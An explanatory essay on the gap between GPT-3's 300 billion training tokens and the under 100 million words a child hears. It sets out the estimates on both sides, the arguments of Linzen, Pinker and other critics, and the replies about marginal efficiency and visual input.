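# GPT-3's data inefficiency compared with children's language learning, and what it shows about AI

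## How GPT-3 was trained and how much language a child hears

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. OpenAI, an American AI company, presented it in 2020 after training it on 300 billion tokens of text, or about 225 billion English words. A child learns a native language from far fewer words, hearing under 100 million before growing up, by the most common estimate. The ratio between the two amounts, the data gap, is more than two thousand to one for GPT-3.

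Some researchers took the gap between GPT-3's training data and the language a child hears as evidence that language models do not learn as people do. Some commentators went further and doubted that such models were anywhere near artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human cognitive work. Others replied that a count of words leaves out most of what a child learns from, or that an inefficient learner can still become generally capable if it gets enough data. All of these arguments start from the same few numbers, which are less precise than they look, especially the ones for children.

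### How a language model learns

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, each of them a word or part of one. A common word like "water" is usually a single token, while "photosynthesis" may take several. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. Researchers measure language models' training data in tokens and children's language exposure in words, so any comparison needs a conversion, which some writers skip.

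During training the model receives a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "she filled the kettle with", a good model gives "water" a high probability and "gravel" a low one. The training procedure then checks how much probability the model had given to the token that really follows. The average penalty over all the tokens is the loss:

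$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. The more probability the model gives to the tokens that actually occur, the lower the loss. After each batch of text, the procedure slightly changes the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss. The model learns grammar and facts only because they help it predict the next token, without anyone labeling the nouns or explaining the past tense.

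This stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, is called pretraining. Before GPT-3, developers usually followed it with fine-tuning, which is further training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of one task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues tested whether a large enough model could do without fine-tuning. They put an instruction or some worked examples (typically 10 to 100) into the prompt, the text the model has to continue, and did not change the model's weights. In one test, they gave GPT-3 a few clumsy English sentences with corrections, then a new clumsy sentence, which it corrected. Picking up a task from the prompt is called in-context learning. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and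 71.2% with several.

Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, means how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. GPT-3 can pick up a task from one example or a few dozen in its prompt, which is not so far from what a person needs, but it needed a vast amount of text in pretraining. Brown and colleagues themselves listed poor sample efficiency during pretraining among the model's limitations. They noted that GPT-3 "still sees much more text during pre-training than a human sees" in a lifetime, and suggested that better algorithms or experience of the physical world might help.

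The data gap is only a proxy for a difference in sample efficiency, though. A proper comparison would measure how much data each learner needed to reach the same performance. The data gap is just the ratio of two amounts of language, and a five-year-old and GPT-3 are good at different things.

### GPT-3's training figures

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues trained it and seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens. GPT-3's training took more than 90,000 batches, each containing 3.2 million tokens, or about 2.4 million words. A child in a household with little talk may hear only slightly more words in a year than one batch contains.

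Many writers nevertheless say that GPT-3 was trained on 500 billion tokens. That figure is roughly the size of the dataset, which had five parts:

| Part of the dataset | Size in tokens | Passes during training |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages collected by following links) | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 0.43 |
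| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3.4 |

The sizes add up to 499 billion tokens, but OpenAI did not train the model on all of them. It drew more heavily on the parts it considered better written, so by the end of training GPT-3 had processed Wikipedia more than three times but less than half of the Common Crawl text. The 300 billion training tokens include those repeats. The passes in the table imply about 240 billion distinct tokens.

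Some good sources give the larger number. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023), a short article that also contains some of the most useful estimates of children's input, is one of them. Using 500 billion instead of 300 billion makes the gap about 1.7 times too large. Treating tokens as words as well makes it 2.2 times too large. Neither error matters much when the gap is a factor of thousands, but together they explain much of the disagreement among published ratios.

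### How much a child hears

Nobody has recorded everything a person hears from birth to adulthood, so every estimate extrapolates from a sample, usually taken in the first few years of life.

*How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020) estimates that a child hears fewer than 100 million words before adulthood. The GPT-3 paper cites it for its own comparison with people. The estimate rests on three studies of young children. In the oldest, the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley observed 42 American families for an hour a month until the children turned three. *The Early Catastrophe* (Hart and Risley, 2003) reports that the average child heard 616 words an hour in families on welfare, 1,251 in working-class families and 2,153 in professional ones. Assuming a 14-hour waking day, they scaled these rates up to 3.2, 6.5 and 11.2 million words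 a year, and to about 13, 26 and 45 million by the age of four. Papers on language models often quote the lowest yearly figure as "3 million words a year".

This well-known result is based on thin data. Only six of the families were on welfare, and an observer sat in the home during every recorded hour, which may have made some parents talk more. Hart and Risley called the totals a first approximation. If their rates held until age thirteen, children in the three groups would have heard about 42, 85 and 146 million words by then, and the child in the professional family would have passed 100 million at around nine. So some children may hear more than 100 million words, even according to one of the studies behind that figure.

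The second study followed one boy, the son of a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in far more detail. His family fitted every room of the house with cameras and microphones. In *Predicting the birth of a spoken word*, Roy, Frank and colleagues (2015) analysed the recordings from when he was 9 to 24 months old and counted about 8 million words. That total includes the boy's own speech, not just what he heard. But the recordings covered only about 70% of his waking hours, and the team transcribed nearly 90% of them. Correcting for both gaps gives 12 to 13 million words in 15 months, or roughly 10 million a year.

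*The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that his home was talkative, but not extraordinarily so. The project recorded infants at home for 12 to 14 hours a day over much of their first thousand days. Automatic transcripts of the speech near each of the eight children analysed so far contain between 6 and 27 million words. One of the eight had about 10 million a year. Part of the spread comes from differences in how much usable recording each home produced, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean a quiet household.

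The best evidence on ordinary families comes from small recorders that children wear in their clothing all day, with software that estimates the number of adult words spoken within earshot. In 329 English-speaking families in the Denver area, children older than four months were around about 12,600 adult words per 12-hour day, or 4.6 million a year. If the rate for children under four held through the school years, which is a big assumption, the total would be 60 million by thirteen and 83 million by eighteen. In a family one standard deviation above the average, it would reach 80 million by thirteen and pass 100 million at about sixteen. The count leaves out television and other children's talk. *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of child-sized training sets in 45 languages, also uses recordings of this kind to put an English learner's total from infancy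 to maturity at under 100 million words.

Linzen's third study concerns the Tsimane, a people of forager-farmers in Bolivia, whose adults spend about a fifteenth as much time per hour talking to their children as highly educated American families do. This figure covers only speech addressed to the child. Children also overhear a great deal, so it doesn't show that Tsimane children hear only a fifteenth as much language, which would make the data gap far larger for them. Tseltal Mayan children under three hear 3.63 minutes of speech an hour directed at them and 21 minutes directed at others, according to *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*. The Shipibo-Konibo recordings in *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* averaged 3.9 minutes of directed speech and 16.3 minutes of surrounding speech an hour, and the same paper cites 3.13 and 35.9 minutes for children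 who grow up with Yélî Dnye.

It is an open question how much overheard speech should count. Some of it is muffled or comes from across a yard, and several people may be talking at once. In day-long recordings of 24 young children from a forager-farming population in lowland Bolivia, counting overlapping and background voices as well as near and clear speech quadrupled the estimate of total input. This fourfold difference comes only from the definition of input, and it is larger than most of the differences people argue about on the model's side.

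Frank handles this uncertainty by giving upper and lower bounds. The upper bound is about 1 million words heard a month, or 60 million by age five and about 200 million by twenty. The lower bound is 100,000 a month, or 6 million by five and about 30 million by twenty. The upper rate is close to what the corrected count for the professor's son implies. Most versions of the 100-million figure ignore reading. Someone who reads two or three 100,000-word books a week adds about 10 million words a year, and Frank puts the upper bound for a literate twenty-year-old at around 400 million words, heard and read.

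Together, these studies support 100 million words as a fair round number for what a teenager has heard. That is probably somewhat high for an average American home and too low for a very talkative one, so it isn't a strict maximum. The variation hardly matters for a comparison with GPT-3, because even 400 million words is tiny next to GPT-3's 225 billion.

### The ratio, and which age it refers to

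The usual calculation is short. Three quarters of 300 billion tokens is 225 billion words, and

$$\frac{225{,}000{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000{,}000} = 2{,}250.$$

That is a little over three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For a five-year-old at Frank's lower bound of 6 million words, the same division gives 37,500, or more than four and a half orders of magnitude. The two ratios differ only because the child's word count differs. The table repeats the calculation for other ages, using the monthly rates above.

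| Age | Words at Frank's lower bound | GPT-3's multiple | Words at the upper bound | GPT-3's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 million | 94,000 | 24 million | 9,400 |
| 5 | 6 million | 37,500 | 60 million | 3,750 |
| 13 | 15.6 million | 14,400 | 156 million | 1,440 |
| 20 | 30 million | 7,500 | 400 million, with reading | 560 |

Published estimates of the gap range from three to five orders of magnitude, mainly because writers choose different figures from a table like this one. Frank gives both ends of the range, with up to five orders of magnitude between language models and children and at least three between the models and even the most literate adults. If we use 500 billion for GPT-3, that is about 83,000 times the figure for the five-year-old in a quiet household and 1,250 times the figure for the heavy reader. If we use the 225 billion words that GPT-3 actually went through,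 the gap with the heavy reader falls slightly below three orders of magnitude. The choice of model also matters, since later models were trained on more text.

Age causes the most confusion, because writers switch between the very different amounts a child has heard by the time it first speaks grammatically, by age five and by age thirteen. The boy in the recorded house was combining words frequently at 25 months, in utterances that averaged about two and a half words. Even at Frank's upper rate, he had heard only about 25 million words by then. All of the children that Hart and Risley followed had learned to talk by three, including those in the welfare families, who had heard about 10 million words at a rate of 3.2 million a year. An estimate of 100 million words is therefore several times too high for the speech a child needs to begin speaking in sentences, and the gap with GPT-3 is closer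 to a factor of 10,000 or 20,000 than 2,250.

Frank gives the example of a five-year-old learning the rules of a new board game at school, which even children who have heard very little language can do. This is the nearest match to GPT-3's in-context learning, and the right word count for comparison is between 6 and 60 million. The 100-million figure fits a thirteen-year-old, who has a much larger vocabulary and years of schooling. OpenAI also tested GPT-3 on answering trivia questions and writing news articles. The sensible comparison for those tasks is with a well-read adult, and the data gap is smallest there. People look more efficient than they are if a toddler's word count is paired with an adult's abilities, and less efficient if a teenager's count is paired with a toddler's grammar.

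### Training data since GPT-3

The amount of text that models train on has grown a great deal since 2020, while children hear about as much language as they did then. In 2023 Frank listed Chinchilla, a model from the AI company DeepMind, at about 1 trillion tokens and an industry model at 3.6 trillion. The second figure came from a leak, as many companies keep the size of their training sets secret. In 2025 Jumelet and colleagues wrote that the training corpora of current language models surpassed 10 trillion words. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) writes that even open-source models now routinely train on trillions of words. He keeps the estimate for children at 100,000 to 1 million words a month, with an approximate upper bound of 30 to 40 million by the age of three.

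Ten trillion words is about 44 times what GPT-3 processed in training. It is 100,000 times a child's 100 million words, compared with 2,250 times for GPT-3, and about 1.7 million times what the five-year-old in the quiet household has heard. This does not necessarily make newer models worse learners. Their developers used more text to get much more capable systems, and we cannot tell from the size of a corpus how little of it a 2026 model would have needed to match GPT-3. But the gap in raw data has so far widened as the models have improved.

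## The argument that so large a gap means a different kind of learning

According to this argument, a learner that needs thousands of times more language than a child must be doing something different with it. Linzen, the cognitive scientist behind the 100-million-word estimate, made the most careful early version of the argument in May 2020, just before GPT-3 appeared. He was writing about older models and criticising how his field evaluated them.

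### Linzen on leaderboards and inductive bias

At the time, researchers ranked language models on leaderboards such as SuperGLUE, which averages scores on several tests of language understanding. Developers could pretrain a model on any amount of text before fine-tuning it for the tests, and the leaderboard showed only the final score. The leading model, T5, averaged 88.9%, compared with 89.8% for untrained human annotators. BERT, an older model, had scored more than 20 points lower than T5. Linzen pointed out that the two models had much the same design and that the main difference was scale. He worked out the number of words in each training corpus himself, because developers often gave the size only in gigabytes. The last column below shows his figures divided by 100 million words.

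| Model | Date | Words in training corpus | Multiple of a person's 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | October 2018 | 3.3 billion | 33 |
| XLNet | June 2019 | 13 billion | 130 |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 28 billion | 280 |
| T5 | October 2019 | 130 billion | 1,300 |

The corpora grew about fortyfold in a year, and GPT-3's 225 billion words continued the trend. A model that learned a great deal from tens of millions of words would lose to T5 on such a leaderboard, even if it was the better learner. Linzen worried that models like T5 might work well only with far more data than any person gets. In that case, he argued, the field was rewarding designs that would not lead to human-like efficiency.

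Linzen connected efficiency with human-like learning through inductive bias, whatever makes a learner prefer some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well. Many possible rules fit any set of sentences. A learner with plenty of data can start with weak preferences, because counterexamples will eventually rule out most of the wrong rules. A child hears too little for that, so it has to favor the right kind of rule early on. Linzen thought people's strong biases probably come from both innate building blocks and experience with many different learning problems.

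His evidence that models lacked such biases came from their mistakes. In one common test, a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The people paid to write the contradictions often just inserted "not", so models learned to answer "contradiction" whenever they met a negation. This shortcut works on test items by the same writers but fails on pairs like "the man is not sleeping" and "the man is awake", which agree. BERT scored high on one such test but was still likely to conclude that "the detective followed the suspect" implies "the suspect followed the detective". Its sensitivity to word order varied widely with the random starting weights used in fine-tuning and the order of the examples, so it apparently had no strong preference for or against using word order. When researchers added examples in which word order mattered, BERT's answers became more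 like people's. It could learn the right rule, but it needed data to learn what a person would have assumed.

These mistakes make the argument much stronger. A model could need more words than a child for many reasons, but if it also makes generalizations that no person would make, that suggests it is a different kind of learner. However, fine-tuned models made these mistakes, and OpenAI tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning, so the mistakes aren't necessarily evidence against GPT-3.

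Linzen's proposals were fairly modest. He wanted leaderboards with standard training corpora, some of them smaller than 100 million words. The competition described in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) later provided something close to this. He also wanted researchers to train and test models separately in several languages, because children can learn any language without learning English first. He doubted that children's non-verbal experience could make up for the difference in words, but he wanted experiments to test this. He accepted that existing models were of considerable practical value. His paper is about language and doesn't discuss AGI.

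### What GPT-3's developers claimed

Brown and colleagues cited Linzen's paper and described GPT-3's poor sample efficiency in pretraining as a weakness that language models broadly share. The only progress toward human efficiency they claimed was in "test-time sample efficiency", meaning how few examples a trained model needs in its prompt.

Brown and colleagues were unsure how much GPT-3 really learned from the examples in its prompt. They thought it must have learned to translate during pretraining, with the examples only showing it which task to perform. Unscrambling words and using made-up ones looked more like skills it learned from the examples themselves. They added that it isn't clear what people learn from scratch either.

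The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *GPT-3*, was more sceptical. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 did better with one example than with none, but further examples hardly helped, as they should if it were learning from them. For arithmetic, Brown and colleagues put 50 solved problems in the prompt, though someone who can already add would learn nothing from the fiftieth. The TriviaQA scores show a milder version of the same pattern, with the first example adding 3.7 points and all the others together adding 3.2. But nostalgebraist found the test with made-up words remarkable. Given the definition of "farduddle" (to jump up and down really fast), GPT-3 used the word sensibly in a sentence, and it succeeded in all six such trials, although that is a small sample. If the flat curves are better evidence of how GPT-3 learns, it was inefficient in pretraining and learned little afterwards, which would make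 the contrast with children sharper.

### Pinker's version

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote the most quotable version of the argument in a letter. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published it on his blog, with a reply, as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Steven Pinker's website (2022) gives the date as June 27, 2022.

Pinker first separated two questions. The scientific question is whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does. The engineering question is whether scaling up such models is the way to build better, humanlike AI, or whether that requires other mechanisms, such as a knowledge database and explicit reasoning. He thought the questions were related, because a model that can't do what people do can't be a good theory of the human mind. But he noted that a machine can match or exceed a natural system while working differently, as airplanes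 do.

He used the data gap to answer the scientific question. He wrote that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, or "about 10,000 years of continuous speech", while children "get pretty good after 3 years".

The conversion into years is reasonable. Someone who spoke at 150 words a minute for 14 hours every day would say about 46 million words a year, and would need nearly 11,000 years to say half a trillion. But half a trillion is the number of tokens in GPT-3's dataset. GPT-3 processed 225 billion words, which would take the same speaker about 4,900 years.

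Pinker's figure of 10,000 years is based on more than double GPT-3's actual word count, but it still understates the gap because it assumes continuous speech, which no child hears. At Frank's upper rate of a million words a month, a child would need almost 19,000 years to hear as many words as GPT-3 processed, and at his lower rate about 190,000. By the age of three, a child has heard between 3.6 and 36 million words. GPT-3's total is 6,250 to 62,500 times that, whereas comparing 10,000 years with three suggests a ratio of only about 3,300.

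Besides the word count, Pinker mentioned GPT-3's failures of common sense, which Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had been collecting. He wrote that baby talk is very different from the output of a partly trained GPT. People use language to express their intentions in all sorts of situations, while GPT-3 extends text, a task that people aren't particularly good at. Children, unlike GPT-3, need social and perceptual context to make sense of what they hear. His example was that hearing children of deaf parents don't learn spoken language from radio and television.

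Pinker gave each of these points a sentence or less and no data, but some are better evidence than the word count. If GPT-3 learned as a child does, only more slowly, then a partly trained GPT ought to sound something like a toddler. That test concerns the course of learning, so it doesn't depend on estimates of how much children hear. Relatedly, Frank found in 2026 that children, unlike language models, learn more from each additional stretch of language than from the one before.

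The point about radio and television suggests that children and GPT-3 learn differently, but it also complicates the argument from the size of the gap. If children depend on social and perceptual context, then words are only part of what they learn from, and a comparison of word counts leaves out the rest.

On the engineering question, Pinker thought the concept of general intelligence was meaningless, since there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He did not say that the data gap put GPT-3 far from AGI, and he mentioned data only when endorsing Marcus and Davis's view that "astronomical training sets at best compensate" for the lack of a world model, an internal representation of how things in the world behave.

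Aaronson didn't dispute the word count, and he agreed that GPT-3 fails to model the world the way people do, but he objected to the claim about general intelligence. He argued that an AI that said whatever Einstein would say, but thought a thousand times faster, would surely count as superintelligent, so whether anyone can build one is a matter of engineering. Neither man drew a conclusion about AGI from how much GPT-3 had read.

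### What other critics of GPT-3 argued

The critics who doubted in 2020 that GPT-3 was a step toward AGI relied on evidence other than the data gap. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis based their case on GPT-3's errors. In one of their prompts, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story with the drinker's death. In another, a lawyer with stained suit pants owns a clean and stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 had him wear it to court. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns how people use words in relation to other words but learns nothing about the world.

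When they discussed the amount of data, they compared GPT-3 with its predecessor, GPT-2, and never with a child. They wrote that a hundred times more input data had helped "only a bit". (The hundredfold figure is closer to the growth in parameters, from 1.5 billion to 175 billion. Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, put the growth in data at 25 times.) They complained that the extra data had made GPT-3 more fluent without making it reliable. That is a claim about what more data can achieve, and it could be true of a learner that needed very little data to begin with.

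Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote in October 2020 that building intelligent machines by scaling up language models was like building high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon. The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020) reports that he supported this with a study in which GPT-3 made basic errors in medical tasks. Analytics Drift's *Yann LeCun Ruptures The GPT-3 Hype With A FB Post* quotes him explaining that GPT-3's knowledge is shallow and disconnected from the reality behind the text. His explanation concerns grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to.

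Lake and Murphy, a cognitive scientist and a psychologist, came closest to Linzen's subject, because they asked whether language models could serve as theories of how people represent meaning. They listed five things that people's knowledge of words allows them to do:

- describe what they see
- choose words to suit their goals
- follow instructions
- combine concepts in new ways
- change their beliefs because of what someone tells them

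None of the five is about how much data a learner needs. Lake and Murphy tested GPT-2 and BERT because they had no access to GPT-3. BERT classed squirrels as mammals when the prompt used the plural and as birds when it used the singular. GPT-2 rated "are rusty" as more typical of new saws than of ancient ones. Lake and Murphy thought GPT-3 might do better on combinations of concepts but was no closer than GPT-2 to having grounding or goals.

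Lake and Murphy thought the size of the training corpus mattered for a different reason. So much text probably includes most of the phrases in a psychologist's test, so a model's good score may show familiarity rather than understanding. They also suspected that a larger and less carefully filtered corpus contains more contradictory statements about any given fact, which could make a model's beliefs less stable. They did not predict that such models would fail as technology. They noted that earlier researchers had a mixed record when they declared tasks impossible for machines, and said they did not want to join them.

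The comparison with children became more common after ChatGPT's release, mostly among people who study language. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) argues that learning from big data "is not human". Its example is the admission test for American law schools, on which GPT-4 outscored about 88% of test takers, whereas the young adults who pass the test have not read trillions of sentences.

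### The premises

None of these writers set the argument out step by step. Put in its strongest form, it needs three premises:

1. The counts are comparable. A word in GPT-3's training text is worth about as much as a word that a child hears, and words are most of what both of them learn from.
2. The abilities are comparable. With those amounts of language, the child does at least as well as GPT-3 at whatever is being compared.
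3. The difference lies in the learner. GPT-3 needs more data because of how it learns, and not because of what it started with, how large it is or what its developers trained it to do.

If all three are true, GPT-3 learns in a different way from a child.

Most objections have been to the first premise, because children also learn by seeing, touching and talking with people. The second premise deserves more attention than it gets. Pinker compared GPT-3 with a three-year-old, who speaks well but would do badly at TriviaQA. The comparison between GPT-4 and law students is better because both take the same test. But GPT-4 also knows a great deal that no law student does, and some of its training data went toward learning it.

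The second premise is also uncertain because GPT-3 might have mastered basic grammar in the first 1% of its training. To test the premise, we need to know what a model can do with only as much language as a child gets. Frank (2023) wrote that models trained on human-like amounts of data could at best produce incoherent "autocomplete", far short of his five-year-old with the board game. If he is right, the second premise holds, but it rests on experiments with small models rather than on GPT-3's word count.

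The third premise is the hardest to defend. GPT-3 began training with random weights, while a child is born with a brain that evolution has shaped. Many linguists stress this difference, arguing from the "poverty of the stimulus" that children hear too little to account for all they learn about their language, so much of that knowledge must be innate. On this view, a child needs less data largely because it starts with more knowledge, and the two could learn from data in quite similar ways. Linzen's "innate building blocks" allow for the same possibility. This refutes the argument only if "a different kind of learning" refers just to what happens once the data arrive. If the phrase also covers inborn biases, then a different starting point is enough to make the learning different in kind.

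The training objective may also explain the gap. As Brown and colleagues noted, GPT-3's objective weights every token equally, however much or little each prediction matters. A child can ignore most of what is said on the radio, but GPT-3's training penalised it for every badly predicted token, even in boilerplate. A better objective might save a lot of data without any other change to the system.

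Another possibility is that children get better data. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) tested part of this idea by training models on children's conversations. The natural progression from simple to complex speech gave the models no special benefit, which suggests that the difference lies in the learner, perhaps in how children interact with what they hear.

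### Two conclusions

The three premises support the conclusion that GPT-3 is not a good model of how people learn language. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review, reaches much the same conclusion, saying that a gap of four to five orders of magnitude "seriously undermines" the relevance of large language models to debates about how people acquire language. But the models keep some relevance. The same review grants that models which learn structure from strings of words plausibly weaken the strongest claims that such learning is impossible even in principle, and a model can do this even if it learns inefficiently.

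The conclusion that GPT-3 and its successors are not near AGI is a different matter. It needs a fourth premise:

4. A system cannot do the full range of human cognitive work unless it learns about as efficiently as people do.

The first three premises don't imply this. Pinker's airplane shows why, since it flies without flapping its wings. LeCun's airplane illustrates the opposite possibility. It breaks altitude records but never reaches the moon, because it depends on air and the air runs out. To apply his analogy to the data gap, one would have to show that language models depend on something, presumably text, that runs out before they become generally capable.

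A better reason to believe the fourth premise is that human work itself involves learning from a few examples. New employees pick up a job in weeks, and scientists often have only a handful of observations. Pinker hinted at this in his response to Aaronson, writing that the current route to an artificial Einstein would be to train a network on billions of physics problems and their solutions. Nobody has billions of solved problems for a theory that doesn't exist yet. But this reason concerns how much a model needs to learn something new after pretraining, so nostalgebraist's flat curves are more worrying here than the 225 billion words.

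One could also argue that GPT-3 needed so much text because it had no model of the world and made up for that with more text, which is how Pinker read Marcus and Davis. The missing world model would then be the obstacle to AGI, and the data gap would be indirect evidence that it was missing. GPT-3's mistakes about grape juice and bathing suits are more direct evidence, and Marcus and Davis could present them without knowing how many words a child hears.

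## The reply that counting words is an unfair comparison

Most defenders of language models accept the word counts but object that the counts leave out most of what a person learns from, or that a child and GPT-3 are learning to do different things. Some argue that a fair count would show that GPT-3 needed no more data than a person, which would remove the gap if true. Others accept that a child needs far less data and explain why. Their explanations don't refute Linzen or Pinker, and often support them by describing a way the two learners differ.

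### Learning one more thing

In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked in an online discussion how many times a fact has to appear in GPT-3's training text before GPT-3 can state it. GPT-3 could roughly identify several people in his circle, most of them not famous. Many of their names had about 10,000 Google results, so he guessed that the training text had mentioned each person a hundred or a thousand times. Another participant then tried an Estonian politician with 33,000 results, and GPT-3 misidentified him as a software developer. Perhaps the training text just contained a lot of writing about AI.

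Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, suggested distinguishing total from marginal sample efficiency. Total sample efficiency depends on how much data a learner needs to build an ability from scratch, and Carey agreed that GPT-3's was poor. But he thought GPT-3 did as well as a person on marginal sample efficiency, which depends on how much data a trained learner needs to add one more skill.

Kokotajlo went further and questioned the total as well. His comparison looked like this:

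| | GPT-3 | A 20-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Text read | 300 billion tokens | 300 million tokens |
| Speech heard | None | 150 million tokens |
| Video seen | None | $10^{16}$ pixels |
| Readings needed to remember a new fact | One or two | One or two |

The estimate of 300 million tokens is based on ten hours of reading a week for twenty years, which is generous because nobody reads from birth. GPT-3 needed a thousand times more text. Kokotajlo wasn't sure that people were more efficient when speech and video were also counted, but he said he didn't trust this reasoning enough to rely on it.

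The bottom row is the weakest part of the table. The best evidence for it in the discussion came from a 2020 paper. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* got GPT-2 to reproduce 604 passages from its training data word for word. Some of these appeared in only one document, and Kokotajlo thought that was about as good as human memory. But a single document can contain the same text many times. The paper lists nine random strings that GPT-2 had memorized from one document each, and each string occurred between 10 and 311 times in its document. The paper also tested web addresses that one document repeated different numbers of times. The largest GPT-2 model reproduced every address that occurred at least 33 times, and none of the listed ones that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest model reproduced none without extra help.

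So GPT-2 needed dozens of exposures rather than one or two. Larger models need fewer, and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern writes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that GPT-3 can memorize whole pages after training on them once. Hardly anyone could do that, so models don't seem to be worse than people at rote memory. But learning a fact involves more than repeating it. One participant proposed putting invented sentences such as "Ixlthubs live in the water" into a model's training text, then checking whether it gave a higher probability to "Ixlthubs cannot survive on land". That would have been a better test of Kokotajlo's bottom row.

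The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, rejects the claim about marginal efficiency. He writes that AI companies need hundreds of human experts to teach a model each skill, even one as ordinary as converting old documents into tidy Word files. The experts write sample answers and grading criteria, and the industry that employs them earns billions of dollars a year. An educated person, Patel notes, doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. A model in training also attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student may practise a textbook problem once or twice.

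Patel's evidence is mostly job advertisements, which show what companies buy rather than the minimum a model needs. A company selling a product to millions of people will pay for reliability. Still, it would be odd for companies to spend so much if a model could learn a lasting skill from a few examples.

Carey and Patel can both be largely right, because a model can learn from the text in its prompt or through changes to its weights. Samuel Knoche (2026), in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, points out that the best models often pick up a new notation from one example, and can use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. This learning happens in the prompt, so a model loses the skill by the next conversation unless someone supplies the material again. To make a skill permanent, developers usually change the weights, which takes far more data.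 OpenAI's guide to fine-tuning GPT-3, for example, recommended at least 500 examples for a chatbot. Carey's reply therefore removes the gap for many tasks that fit in a prompt, but not for skills that a person would learn once and keep.

### What a child sees

The video in Kokotajlo's table is the basis of the most popular reply, which is that children get more data than language models once we count their senses. LeCun made the best-known version of the calculation in slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard. He assumed that the two optic nerves have 2 million fibres between them, that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds:

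$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \times 57{,}600{,}000 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}.$$

For a language model, LeCun assumed 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes. By this count, the child has received about 57 times as much data as the model. Under the same assumptions, the multiple is about 170 by age twelve.

Knoche likes the argument but thinks these numbers are too high. Measurements on guinea pig eyes suggest about 10 bits per fibre per second, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so Knoche counts them as 1.2 eyes instead of 2. Training corpora have also grown, to as much as 40 trillion tokens for models whose developers publish the number. Text is partly predictable, and he estimates that a token carries about 4 bits of information even though it takes 16 to store. With these corrections, a twelve-year-old has received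 $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ bits through the eyes, which is still 15 times the $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ bits in the corpus.

His figure for the fibres holds up fairly well. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* gives averages of 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of guinea pig cells, and *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* gives 7.5 bits a second for awake mice. LeCun has also lowered his own estimate. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as saying that the optic nerve carries about one megabyte a second. At that rate, the four-year-old has received roughly $10^{14}$ bytes, the same as the text used to train a large language model.

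A bigger problem is deciding where in the visual system to measure. *The restless brain* says that about 10 billion bits a second reach the retina, 1 million leave it and 10,000 arrive at the layer of the visual cortex that receives signals from the eyes. The table below shows each rate multiplied by Knoche's 200 million waking seconds, alongside two bodies of text counted at 4 bits a token.

| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Multiple of GPT-3's training text | Multiple of 40 trillion tokens |
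|---|---|---|---|
| Light reaching the retina | 10 billion | 1.7 million | 12,500 |
| Optic nerves, by Knoche's estimate | 12 million | 2,000 | 15 |
| Optic nerves, by the lower estimate | 1 million | 170 | 1.25 |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | 1.7 | 0.01 |

The child comes out ahead of GPT-3 in every row, but whether it comes out ahead of a 2026 model depends on the row. The lower estimate for the optic nerves implies only about one bit per fibre per second, well below the measurements in guinea pigs and mice, so Knoche's estimate is probably closer. But it isn't obvious that we should count at the optic nerve if the brain discards most of that information before the cortex can learn from it.

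Gwern calls the raw bitrate of the senses meaningless, because most of what a person sees in an hour is the same room. The blog post *On the efficiency of human intelligence* answers that text repeats itself too, since people write about the same subjects every day. That is true, but Knoche's calculation already discounts text for its predictability. It discounts vision only for compression in the eye, not for the hours spent looking at the same wall, so the factor of 15 is probably too high.

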